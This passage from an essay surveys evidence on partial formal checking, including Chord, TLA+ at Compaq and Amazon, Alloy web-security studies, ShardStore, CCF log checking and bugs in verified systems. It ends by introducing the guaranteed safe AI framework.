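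How much these errors matter in practice is uncertain. In a review published with the paper, David Wetherall pointed out that working systems must survive worse faults than the ones Zave considered and may have other ways to deal with a broken ring. Other critics said the flaws were either obvious to anyone implementing Chord or extremely unlikely to cause trouble. Zave replied that some implementations did contain them, and that nobody could estimate the odds of trouble without knowing each implementation's timing. She had also looked at the websites of ten implementations and found no mention of which version of the protocol they used.

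### Two proofs of the corrected version

Zave's corrected protocol fills a new member's list of successors immediately and checks that a member is alive before pointing to it. The original network started with one member, but the corrected version needs at least *r* + 1, where *r* is the number of entries in each list, counting the successor and its backups.

In 2015 Zave proved this version correct, assuming that *r* + 1 members never leave. She used Alloy to check that every operation preserved her invariant in all networks with up to nine nodes and lists of up to three entries. She gave several reasons for trusting such a small check. The remaining errors came from lists that wrap all the way round the ring, which gets harder as the ring grows. Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem suggested that problems in rings appear at small sizes, though it doesn't cover Chord, whose properties concern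 the whole ring. She also found that, with two entries per list, going from five nodes to six produced many new counterexamples, but going beyond six or allowing three entries produced none.

This levelling off is reasonable evidence, but the eight-slot table would also look safe at every size from one to eight. The argument about wrapping is stronger because it gives a reason why larger rings should be safer.

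Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, then gave a manual proof for networks of any size, along with a new Alloy check using the same bounds. She no longer needed any permanent members. The new invariant has two parts:

- Every list contains at least one live member.
- At least *r* + 1 members are "principal", meaning that no member's list skips over them.

If member 27's list is 29 and 34, for example, it skips 30, so 30 isn't principal. Principal members stop lists from wrapping round the ring. A member followed by its list makes *r* + 1 entries. If some member appeared twice among them, the list would have gone all the way round between the two appearances, so it would include every other principal member, of which there are at least *r*. With the two copies, that would make at least *r* + 2 entries, but there are only *r* + 1. Zave used similar arguments to derive all four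 properties needed for correctness. As *It Takes a Village* (2025) points out, the invariant looks nothing like the properties that Chord's designers had claimed.

The manual proof covers networks of every size and explains why the protocol works. It also shows that each repair brings the pointers closer to their correct values, so repairs must eventually finish. The Alloy check shows only that a network that needs repair always has a useful step available, which doesn't rule out the network repeating the same steps forever.

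But Zave doubted that she could have found the manual proof without Alloy. The obvious invariants weren't strong enough, and the tool kept her from spending too long trying to prove false statements. It also guarded against mistakes in the manual proof, which contained one. Zave's web page *How to Make Chord Correct*, which has the same title as her 2015 paper, corrects a step in the published argument that lists are always in order. Alloy had already verified that theorem for up to nine nodes, so there was good reason to believe it despite the faulty proof.

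The manual proof also treats one possible deadlock, in which every member of the ring is waiting for the next, as too unlikely to matter. In 2015 Zave had written that only a formal proof for networks of any size, checked by a theorem prover, would be more credible than her Alloy analysis.

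## What partial checking found, and what it cost

An engineer can accept a method that misses some errors if the errors it catches are worth the time. Jackson and Wing expected this to be true of partial specification for everyday software. Most of the evidence since then comes from reports by the people who did the checking, usually on projects where it went well.

### One requirement, four readings

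The International Space Station was to have more than 45 flight computers and about 1.1 million lines of flight code. An independent team reviewed the software requirements, which arrived as drafts in English. The reviewers couldn't choose the notation, and if they took too long, the developers had already moved on. In *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*, Easterbrook and Callahan (1997) tried lightweight methods on the part of these requirements that covered detecting and recovering from faults on the station's main command and control bus, the shared line that links a computer to other devices.

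One of the rules describes, in a single long sentence full of "and" and "or", when the computer should treat every device on the bus as failed and switch to the backups. English has no fixed rule for grouping "A and B or C", and the sentence's time limit of 100 milliseconds could apply to several things. Easterbrook and Callahan asked four people, two of them experts in the subject, to rewrite the rule as a table of the combinations of conditions that trigger the switch. They got four different tables, which disagreed about the number of conditions as well as the combinations.

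Four readers and one requirement make a tiny experiment, but two programmers with different readings are enough to produce incompatible software.

Easterbrook and Callahan then modeled the requirements formally in SCR*, a tool that checks whether the conditions for different actions are mutually exclusive and cover every case. The tool found that some important conditions overlapped. The pair concluded that this result added no value, because the overlaps came from the same unclear wording that the translation had already exposed.

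Easterbrook and Callahan modelled only what they needed for the properties they wanted to test. But each new draft from the developers could still require a new translation, and the reviewers had to trace every problem back to the English text before reporting it. Easterbrook and Callahan considered this an unsolved problem. In 1998, however, Easterbrook and a larger group reported on three studies of spacecraft fault protection and concluded that modelling requirements while they were still changing was worth the effort of maintaining both the English and formal versions.

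### Hand proof and model checking at Compaq

Two projects on the Alpha processor come closer to a comparison between proof and partial checking because they shared many researchers. Each examined a cache-coherence protocol, the rules that keep several processors' copies of memory consistent. *TLA+ Verification of Cache-Coherence Protocols* (Akhiani, Doligez and colleagues, 1999) describes work on the EV6 generation of the processor and early results for its successor, the EV7. *Checking Cache-Coherence Protocols with TLA+* (Joshi, Lamport and colleagues, 2003) gives later counts.

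| | EV6 | EV7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the specification | Three researchers, in about three months | Mainly one engineer, after about eight hours of teaching |
| Length | About 1,900 lines | About 1,800 lines |
| Main analysis | Hand proof of the two parts of the invariant that seemed most important, one of them left half finished | TLC, with one memory location, two data values and two or three processors |
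| Errors outside the specification | One in the protocol and one in the official memory rules | Five in the implementation |

The EV6 project took more than two person-years, of which about seven person-months went into the two proofs. The researchers had expected to find dozens of errors. They found one in the protocol, a wrong table entry that the designers could easily fix. They also found a mismatch between the protocol and the official rules for Alpha memory, and the architects decided to change the rules.

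That is a small result for two years' work, but other methods would probably have missed the error in the table. The simplest way to trigger it involves four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. Akhiani and colleagues thought that testing was very unlikely to find it, and that any realistic finite version of the protocol that contained it would have too many states for a model checker. The later TLC runs on the EV7 covered at most three processors and one memory location, so they would have missed an error that needed four processors and two locations.

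TLC produced a much longer list for the EV7. Once the engineer had removed the simplest mistakes, the team found 66 more in successive versions of the specification:

- 37 were minor slips, such as typing errors, which TLC generally caught within seconds.
- 14 were missing cases, or conditions and claims that were too strict.
- 11 involved sending the wrong message or setting the wrong state.
- 4 were of other kinds.

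TLC found about 90% of these errors, and people found the rest by reading. One that people found appears only in configurations too large for TLC to search.

The tool was less productive than these numbers suggest, because most of the errors were in the TLA+ text and not in the processor. The engineer had introduced them while translating ambiguous English documents. By 2003 the total had reached about 70, including five errors in the implementation. TLC found one of the five directly, and engineers found the other four by feeding paths from TLC into a simulator of the chip, which then behaved in ways the specification did not allow. These paths reach unusual cases that random tests tend to miss.

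The two projects can't show whether proof or model checking gives better value, because the EV7 protocol was simpler and the team began earlier in its design. The researchers joined the EV6 project about two years after the designers had started, when the easy errors were probably gone. They also combined the two methods on the EV7, using TLC to test each proposed invariant on a small instance before trying to prove it. According to Joshi and colleagues, they were then able to sketch a complete proof by hand.

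Compaq's EV7 designers at first refused to learn to read the specification because they considered it a low priority. They agreed after seeing the first report of errors from TLC.

### Web defences that experts had approved

The browser-origin flaw in Jackson's Alloy example came from a larger study, *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010). The researchers wrote about 2,000 lines of Alloy describing browsers, servers, scripts, web requests and the domain name system. They left out page frames, the address bar and bugs in particular browsers. They then added a short description of each of five security mechanisms and used Alloy to search for an attack.

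| Mechanism | Lines added | Time to find a flaw | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin header | 25 | 46 seconds | Yes |
| Cross-origin resource sharing | 80 | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Referer validation | 35 | 40 seconds | No |
| HTML5 forms | 20 | 101 seconds | No |
| WebAuth login | 214 | 638 seconds | No |

Alloy's solver found every bug within two minutes, but for WebAuth, Alloy first took ten minutes to generate the formula. The two-minute figure Jackson gave for the tool in *Alloy* leaves out this generation time.

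The HTML5 flaw shows how a small feature can break a larger system. The draft standard let web forms send two new kinds of request, PUT and DELETE, but only to the site that the form came from. This rule still allowed an attacker's page to send a request to the attacker's own server, which could then redirect it to an honest site. Hundreds of experts had reviewed HTML5 without noticing the flaw, although Akhawe and colleagues admitted that the standard was too big to review easily in full. They recommended that browsers refuse to follow such redirects, and the working group adopted the change.

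WebAuth, a login system used at Stanford and other universities, didn't check that the browser finishing a login was the one that had started it. An attacker could begin a login with their own password and send the final link to a victim, whose browser would then be logged in as the attacker. The team confirmed the attack on Stanford's system and on a similar one at Berkeley, and proposed a fix that ties the start and end of a login to the same browser.

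The current drafts of the standards already fixed the two known flaws, and Alloy found no further attack on the corrected versions. Referer validation was harder to repair because many websites relied on the existing header.

All five searches used a scope of eight, so they cannot rule out errors that appear only in larger examples. When the team checked the repaired HTML5 design at larger scopes, the solver ran out of memory.

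The study also documents a failure of partial checking. The designer of Referer validation had already analysed it in Alloy and concluded that it was secure. That model left out redirects and links between sites, and the attack uses a redirect, so checking the model at a larger scope would not have found it. Redirects are involved in four of the five flaws. After the team had described redirects in the shared library, they could check each new mechanism for such attacks with a few dozen extra lines, so the library is probably a better use of effort than five separate models would be.

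### The radiotherapy machine

Jackson and Wing had made an exception for safety-critical work, but engineers have used partial methods there too. The Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the University of Washington treats tumours with a beam of neutrons. *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, by Ernst, Grossman and colleagues, reported that the system had run for 30 years without a major incident. Its staff were replacing the control software at the time, and already had a 2,100-line Z specification that they had analysed by hand.

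In *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) concentrated on one requirement. The beam must turn off if any machine setting moves outside the limits in the patient's prescription, unless the operator has overridden the check. They built a dependability case, which is an explicit argument that connects a requirement like this to evidence about each part of the system.

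The top level of the case is an Alloy model that states one or more properties for each component, for example that the control software sends a shut-off message when a sensor reading is out of range. Alloy checks that these properties together imply the requirement for sequences of up to ten events, which is long enough for every known treatment scenario. Each property then needs its own evidence. The team wrote an automatic verifier for the control software and smaller tools for the wiring logic and connections, and relied on expert review for the embedded computers, the safety relays and the network. The whole case took 2,700 lines of code, and a computer can recheck it in less than an hour.

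The work turned up these problems in the control software:

- Several calculations depended on a bug in a library. If the engineers had installed a corrected version of the library, one of the calculations could have left the beam on when it should have turned off.
- The check on the beam's angle confused pairs of angles at equal distances from 180°, so it accepted 200° when the prescription was 160°.
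- There were 59 references to records that didn't exist in the program. Most were harmless, but three came from a misspelled name and would have kept the operator from seeing certain error messages.

The engineers fixed the angle check and the misspelled name. They couldn't safely upgrade the library.

They had found the angle error themselves, early in the software's first production run, and had told the researchers only that a bug involved the angle. The verifier then found the error independently, which is a useful test of the verifier, but ordinary operation had already exposed it.

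Alloy's search found none of these three problems, although Jackson listed the project among the uses of Alloy. The verifier found the first two, and a simple checker for broken references found the third. Alloy exposed a gap in the safety argument by producing a case in which the network dropped a message and the beam stayed on, so the team had to state explicitly that the network delivers its messages. The team also learned from the model what each component had to guarantee, so they could build narrow tools for those properties and didn't need a general verifier.

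The result is partial in a different way from the web study's. It covers one requirement of one machine, but the verifier's analysis of the control software is sound and has no limit on size.

### Amazon and the 35-step bug

Amazon's experience did more than any other case to make TLA+ respectable in industry. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, reported that engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and that each time it either revealed subtle bugs they were sure they wouldn't have found otherwise or gave them enough confidence to make the system faster. Engineers at all levels had learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them by working evenings and weekends.

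Chris Newcombe, who started the effort, had assumed that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. Zave's use of Alloy on Chord persuaded him otherwise, so he tried the language himself. He found no practical way to represent some of the data Amazon's designs needed, such as changing sequences of records with several fields, and he switched to TLA+. The limitation came from restricting Alloy so that tools could analyse it, as Jackson and Wing had recommended.

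The best-known result concerns DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed its parts that copy data and recover from failures, had already tested them on a simulated network that lost, repeated and reordered messages. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification of them in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines with eight cores each, found that a particular series of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest path to the error had 35 steps.

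Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug. The error took 35 steps to reach, but the company's engineers had often seen combinations of events at least as complicated. TLC later found two bugs in other algorithms, both serious. Rath fixed all three, and TLC found no further errors in the corrected designs.

The specifications did not cover a different kind of failure, in which a system slows down and stays slow. For example, a server pauses briefly, its clients give up waiting and resend their requests, and the extra requests slow it down further. The system has broken no rule of its design, but customers can't use it. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict this with their tools. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a later account, the Amazon engineers Brooker and Desai rank such failures among the most important causes of downtime in cloud systems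 and describe using simulations to study them.

Brooker and Desai are also less positive about how easy TLA+ is to learn. As it spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with it. Both accounts can be accurate, since the first users had a pressing problem or enough interest to spend their weekends on TLA+. Amazon turned to P, an existing language that it has helped develop since 2019. A design in P consists of machines that send each other messages, a style Amazon's programmers already knew. One team used P when it changed the storage service S3 so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design errors early.

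The company kept using TLA+. Amazon Web Services (2023) reported more than 100 models in its code repository in slides for a TLA+ meeting. Amazon also uses proofs for a few critical security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and the computer that hosts it. This is close to the division of labour that Fisher and colleagues recommended after the helicopter trials.

### Reports from other companies

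In *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024) looked for accounts of TLA+ in industry published between 2013 and 2023. They kept 16 of 290 search results. The companies included Microsoft, Huawei, Alibaba, eBay and MongoDB, and ten of the papers concerned cloud computing. Thirteen described using TLA+ in early design, which is when Jackson and Wing thought finding errors would be most useful.

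All 16 papers reported benefits, mainly finding subtle bugs and understanding the system better. The main complaints were that TLA+ is hard to learn and that it is difficult to decide how much detail to include, because too much makes the number of states explode and too little leaves a model that isn't worth having. Jackson reached a similar view of abstraction from his experience with Alloy.

Unanimous approval from 16 papers is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Bögli and colleagues warned, hardly anyone publishes a paper just to explain why TLA+ was impractical. One of their selection criteria was whether a paper discussed drawbacks, but they couldn't include projects that nobody wrote up. The reports also aren't fully independent, since seven of the 16 cite Amazon's report.

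The review also found that the number of papers is rising by three to four a year. That figure comes from the 261 distinct search results, most of which the reviewers rejected as irrelevant to their questions, so it is poor evidence that industry is using TLA+ more. Bögli and colleagues recommended interviews and expert surveys as a next step. These could reach engineers who tried the method and gave up.

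Twelve years after researchers used Alloy to find the flaw in HTML5 forms, Veronese, Farinier and colleagues (2022) wrote in *WebSpec* that experts were still reviewing browser specifications by hand and that the process was still prone to error.

### What these reports can't measure

None of these projects had a control group. Ideally, a test of whether partial checking is worth the time it takes would give two similar teams the same design and the same number of weeks, with one team using a model checker and the other doing more reviews and tests. The nearest substitute is to look at errors that the usual methods missed. The DynamoDB and HTML5 flaws are persuasive because capable people had already spent a lot of time on those designs. But a newcomer who studies a design closely for several weeks may find errors even without a tool.

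Costs are even harder to compare. The EV6 figure is in person-months, and the DynamoDB figure is one engineer's estimate of a couple of weeks. The web and radiotherapy teams measured their models in lines of code and their checks in computer time, so salary costs are hard to infer. A specification that takes an engineer three weeks and prevents the loss of customers' data is obviously worth the money. But the average return could still be poor if most specifications found nothing, and the published cases can't rule that out.

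Nobody knows how many errors the checks missed. A few were found by accident, such as the attack on Referer validation and the EV7 error that only a human reader could find. Outsiders can't look for missed errors in commercial systems. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a TLA+ mailing list discussion about a major Amazon outage involving DynamoDB in October 2025, a user named Andrew (2025) doubted that anyone outside the company had enough detail to reproduce the bug in a specification.

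### Writing the model or running the tool

If Wing was right that the main benefit of a specification comes from writing it, the model checker is less important than its supporters think. The space station study is the clearest case, since the translation exposed the problem and the tool added nothing. When the Compaq researchers moved on to a protocol for the Itanium processor, writing the specification revealed ambiguities in the English documents and led to two small design changes. TLC couldn't search large enough instances to give them enough confidence in that design, so they used random simulation instead. The radiotherapy team discovered that their model included a nonexistent relay when they tried to look up its number.

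The EV7 project suggests the opposite. The engineer who wrote its specification had thought hard about the protocol, but the specification still contained dozens of errors, most of which TLC found. Someone who writes a specification and never runs it may understand the design better, but the specification will probably contain many errors, and colleagues who rely on it will inherit them.

Writing a specification and running a checker on it also seem to catch different errors. Putting a requirement into a formal language forces the writer to choose between readings of an English sentence and to notice cases that the sentence doesn't cover. It helps much less with an error that depends on 35 events in a particular order, where each step looks reasonable by itself.

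Rath's work on DynamoDB comes closest to separating the two. Before he learned TLA+, he wrote detailed informal proofs of the design, which required at least as much careful thought as a specification. Through the proofs he found several bugs in early versions but missed the one that could lose data. He later judged that writing and checking the TLA+ specification had taken less time than the informal proofs and had been more reliable. This is one engineer's experience, and the specification had the advantage that he had already worked through the design once.

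## Does a checked model say anything about the running code?

TLC could find the DynamoDB error because the error was in the design. If Rath had fixed the design and a programmer had then coded it wrongly, TLC would have missed the mistake, because it does not check the program.

A model checker may confirm the locked counter's design for two processes, but the programmer who codes it may release the lock just before the write instead of just after. The program can then lose updates again, although the design model still passes. Even if the code is right at first, someone may add a function a year later that resets the counter to 0 without taking the lock. Unless someone also updates the design model, it will no longer match the program.

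A refinement proof like seL4's covers the code itself. With a partial design model, engineers also need conformance checking, which tests whether the running code behaves as the model allows. According to the documentation for P, a design language Amazon helps develop, the company's service teams valued design checks but repeatedly asked for something like this as well, since "it's the implementation that gets shipped".

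### Small programs as specifications

In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe how they checked ShardStore, the program that writes customers' data to disk in Amazon's storage service S3. ShardStore had about 44,000 lines of Rust, changed frequently, and already held hundreds of petabytes. They considered full verification impractical for a storage system of that size and complexity.

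Reference models specify how ShardStore's components should behave. Each is a much simpler program that offers the same operations as the real component. ShardStore's index, for example, uses a complicated tree spread across memory and disk to record where each piece of data is. Its reference model is a hash table, an ordinary lookup table in memory. If someone stores a value and then fetches it, both should return the same answer. Together, the reference models total 450 lines, about 1% the size of the implementation.

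The team first wrote reference models in modelling languages such as Alloy and SPIN's Promela, then switched to Rust after discussing maintenance with ShardStore's engineers. They gave up some expressiveness and the checking tools that come with modelling languages. In return, the engineers didn't have to learn a new language, and they could use a reference model in place of the real component in other tests. If they change a component and forget to update its reference model, those tests are likely to break. This is a good way to deal with stale models because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to update a separate document.

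The basic requirement is that ShardStore and the reference model hold the same data after every operation. That is too strict if the machine crashes, because a crash may legitimately lose very recent writes, and it is hard to apply when several operations overlap. Bornholt and colleagues therefore split the requirement into three:

- With one operation at a time and no crashes, the data must match exactly.
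- With one operation at a time and crashes, ShardStore may lose data that it hadn't yet reported as safely on disk, but nothing else.
- With overlapping operations and no crashes, the results must be ones that the operations could have produced one at a time, in an order consistent with when they ran. This property is called linearizability.

For the first requirement, a test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing, fetching, restarting and cleaning up unused space. It applies each operation to both programs and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. When a sequence fails, the tool removes operations and shrinks values for as long as the failure persists. The tool cut one failing sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations and one crash.

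Purely random choices waste many tests. For example, a fetch with a random key will almost never match anything stored earlier. The team therefore biased the tests towards keys already in use, and towards data sizes close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. They tried to keep such adjustments to a minimum, because tests that reflect the engineers' assumptions are less likely to show that those assumptions are wrong.

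### Injected crashes and controlled schedules

To check the second requirement, the tests add crashes to the random sequences. After each restart, they confirm that everything ShardStore had reported as safe is still readable. A program could pass this check by never reporting anything as safe, so the tests also require that after a normal shutdown, ShardStore reports every write as safe.

These tests caught an error in a planned change to the clean-up task, which frees disk space by moving useful chunks of data elsewhere and clearing what remains. A chunk begins with a two-byte marker and a random identifier, and it ends with a second copy of the identifier. If the copies differ, the chunk is damaged. The error needed this sequence:

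1. ShardStore writes a chunk that is slightly too long for one disk page, so the last bytes of the closing identifier go onto the next page.
2. A crash loses the second page. ShardStore hadn't reported the chunk as safe, so it has broken no promise yet.
3. After restarting, ShardStore writes another chunk at the start of the second page and reports it as safe.
4. By chance, the bytes lost from the first chunk are the same as the marker that now stands in their place, so the first chunk looks intact.
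5. The clean-up task accepts the first chunk and skips to where it should end, which is past the start of the second chunk. It never notices the second chunk, and clears the space.

The developer found this by running the tests before submitting the change for review. It is hard to imagine a reviewer spotting it.

Tests of overlapping operations must control the order in which threads run. The team used the tool Loom to try every order for small, critical pieces of code. A complete test of ShardStore takes tens of thousands of steps or more, far too many for Loom, so they built a second tool, Shuttle, which tries orders at random.

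Loom found an error much like the one in the original counter. One task wrote part of the index into a new chunk, but before it recorded the chunk's location, the clean-up task examined the same area of the disk, found that nothing pointed to the chunk, and discarded it. The first task then recorded the location of a chunk that no longer existed. The fix was to lock the area until the first task had finished both steps.

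### What ShardStore's checks found and left out

The checks stopped 16 issues before they reached production. Five occurred in ordinary sequential operation, five involved crashes, and six involved concurrency. Most could have lost or corrupted data on a storage node. S3 keeps copies on several nodes, so a crash error on one of them would mainly have caused a lot of repair work. Two of the 16 appear from their descriptions to have been faults in the reference models, even though the models are only 1% the size of the program. One of these was the fault whose failing test the tool reduced from 61 operations to six.

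Two formal-methods experts worked full-time on checking ShardStore for nine months and a third expert for three months, a total of 21 person-months. The reference models and checking code were about a fifth the size of the implementation. Proofs of other storage systems had been three to ten times as long as the code, and the seL4 proof took 20 person-years for a program a fifth the size of ShardStore. ShardStore's own engineers, none of whom had a background in formal methods, were the last to edit 18% of the checking code.

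In return, Bornholt and colleagues accepted weaker guarantees:

- Random tests can miss errors.
- They didn't check crashes during overlapping operations, because they had found no effective automated way to do it.
- They left availability and performance to other kinds of testing.
- They didn't test what happens when memory or disk space runs out, because they couldn't define which failures were acceptable.
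- They hadn't yet covered much of the code that interprets and routes requests.

The team knew of no missed error that had reached production, but they described one that the tests should have caught. An engineer had added a cache, a store of recently used data, and every test used such a large cache that data was almost never missing from it. The tests therefore rarely ran the code for fetching missing data, and a later change introduced a bug in that code. A human reviewer noticed it. When the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too. This differs from the eight-slot table, where the error was missed because the tests were too small.

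Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes the method as providing "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof. The study itself doesn't claim this or give evidence for it. Measuring what share of the benefits the team got would require finding out which errors remain.

### Matching logs against a specification

Engineers can also record what a system does and check afterwards whether the specification allows it. Amazon built a tool for this, PObserve, in 2023. The user supplies a small program that turns a service's existing logs into timestamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all the machines into a single sequence and checks them against the properties written in P. Brooker and Desai explain in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that it works on logs from both tests and production. Neither their paper nor the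 P documentation gives the number of errors PObserve has found, so it is hard to judge how well it works.

Microsoft has published much better evidence about log checking. Its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) keeps identical logs of transactions on several machines. One machine, the leader, adds entries and the others copy them. An entry is committed once a majority of the machines have it, and after that it must never change. Microsoft based CCF's rules on Raft, a well-known published protocol, but had changed them so much that it was relying on an unproven algorithm.

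In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), Howard, Kuppe and colleagues wrote a TLA+ specification of these rules and checked it against logs from the C++ code. They added 15 logging statements to the code and ran CCF's existing test scenarios. For each log, TLC searched for a run of the specification that fit every recorded event. If there is no such run, the log, the specification or the code is wrong, and someone has to work out which. The logs leave some things out, such as lost messages, so TLC has to try different ways of filling the gaps. Searching for one run that fits, instead of listing all the possibilities, cut the time for one check from about an hour to less than a second.

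The team found six serious bugs in the code. Five could violate safety, and the other could stop the system from making progress.

| Error in the code | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| CCF counted election votes against the wrong group of machines | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking |
| A new leader could commit its predecessor's entries too early | Comparing the code with Raft's rules |
| A leader could commit entries after receiving a rejection | Log checking revealed a mismatch, then simulation of the specification found a 34-state counterexample |
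| A machine could delete committed entries | Log checking of a test that had passed |
| A machine could confirm entries that might not match the leader's | Log checking, during work on the previous error |
| A machine being retired could stop responding too soon | Simulation, after the team made the specification more realistic |

The election error is an example of a correct design implemented incorrectly. Suppose machines 1, 2 and 3 are being replaced by machines 3, 4 and 5. During the change, a new leader needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. The code instead required a majority of all five. Machines 3, 4 and 5 could therefore elect one leader while 1 and 2, which had not yet received the update, elected another. The original code counted votes correctly, but nobody updated the count when CCF gained the ability to change its members. The error did no harm because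 CCF's operators happened to replace machines one at a time.

Log checking found only some of these errors directly. Its larger benefit was forcing the specification to match the code, so TLC's counterexamples usually applied to the real system. Before this, the team had been fixing errors that existed only in the specification, while the code had errors that the specification couldn't reveal. For example, the team's first repair of the second error in the table passed all the tests but was wrong. They discovered this months later, when log checking led them to describe that part of the code more accurately and they reran a simulation.

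The logging took about a day. The rest of the work took about two engineer-months, much of it spent improving TLC and investigating mismatches. A second, simpler specification took one engineer-week. The checks now run automatically as CCF changes.

### When the model and code are too far apart

MongoDB, a database company, had tried the same thing in 2020 and failed. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, recalls that he and a colleague spent ten weeks on it, and the logs never matched the specification. In the code, an old leader steps down before a new one takes over, but the specification deliberately simplified this to a single event because its subject was something else. They also spent a month working out how to record a consistent snapshot of a multithreaded program's state. They stopped after estimating that the next specification would take nearly as much work.

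Partial modelling can make conformance checking harder, because an engineer may need the details the designer left out to match the model with a log. Davis concluded that the specification and the code should agree from the start.

A looser specification would match more logs, but it would also let errors through. *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a log-checking tool for concurrent programs, argues that a precise but wrong model is more useful than a permissive one. A developer investigates when the precise model rejects a log, but nobody notices the strange behaviour that a permissive model accepts. Log checking cannot test behaviour that never appears in the logs, whichever model is used.

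A second MongoDB project worked in the opposite direction, generating tests from a specification. The product synchronised data between phones and a server. Both had to resolve conflicting edits in the same way, but the phones ran C++ and the company had just rewritten the server in Go. Max Hirschhorn translated the most complicated rules into TLA+ in two weeks. TLC crashed on one combination of edits because of an infinite recursion that was also in the C++ code. He then had TLC list every possible run for three participants making one edit each to a three-element list, and turned all 4,913 runs into tests. These tests covered every branch of the code that implemented the rules, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of random tests.

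Engineers can also rerun a single counterexample on the real program. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports seven gaps found by modelling and checking a payment workflow. Running the unmodified code with an emulator of the payment processor directly confirmed two of them. The workflow charged $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid.

Much of the work that caused MongoDB's first project to fail may now be unnecessary. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI writes TLA+ models of existing code and compares them with recorded runs. The system found 249 bugs in concurrent and distributed systems, and all of them also occurred in the running code.

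### Bugs in systems with proofs

Proofs about code still depend on assumptions about the code's surroundings, as seL4's did. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found over more than eight months in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
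|---|---|---|
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before it had safely written the replacement |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion in a Chapar client tested the wrong variable, so it was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

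Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang. Several came from a false assumption about the environment. Chapar's algorithms needed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if communication works as the proof assumes. That is true, and it is the kind of "if" that Wing had pointed out in 1990. (For guaranteed safe AI, the corresponding assumption is that the world model matches the world.)

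One of the 11 occurred while proved code was running. Verdi listed the entries a machine had missed with a function generated from verified source. If a machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory for its nested calls and crashed the leader. The function's logic was correct, but nobody had proved that its nested calls would fit in memory.

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code so that the server no longer ignored duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. They called this a specification bug because applications generally expect each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers disagreed, saying they had known that the specification left this out and thought another part of the system could handle it. So a complete proof had used a specification that was partial in Jackson and Wing's sense, and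 a user who hadn't read the specification closely could easily have expected the proof to guarantee more.

Faulty specifications are still common in verified software. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build such software, audits its own specifications by trying to prove that a specification is false for the reference program, that no program could satisfy it, or that it contradicts another one. The audit found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the benchmark's 43 released projects.

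The absence of protocol bugs is a real success for proof, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They cautioned against comparing the counts, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more features and far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) wanted a comparison between techniques given the same resources. This study, the ShardStore study and the earlier industrial reports all lack one.

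The 12 protocol bugs also made up only about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample. Another 230 concerned storage on a single machine, and 160 concerned management tools. A team that only proved its protocol correct would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place, although protocol bugs may be among the hardest to find by other means.

These results suggest that advocates of complete proof are right about the code they prove, and that Jackson and Wing were right to ask where a project's risks are. Proof also makes the remaining testing easier, because the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools where the bugs lay typically came to only a few hundred lines. Tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

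Amazon combined proof and conformance checking for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. As Brooker and Desai describe, the team wrote one version in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it had several security properties. Customers run a separate version in Rust, which the team tests by comparing its answers with those of the proved version.

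## Can guaranteed safe AI settle for partial checking?

Amazon's engineers could test Cedar by comparing it with a proved version, because both versions do the same well-defined job. Nobody has a proved version of an AI system that drives a car or screens DNA orders, and whether such a system is safe depends on what its actions do outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for mathematical guarantees about these systems. Jeannette Wing, one of the paper's 17 authors, had joined Jackson in 1996 in telling engineers to stop aiming for complete proof. But they exempted safety-critical work, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AI systems to become at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants.

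### World model, safety specification and verifier

In this framework, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

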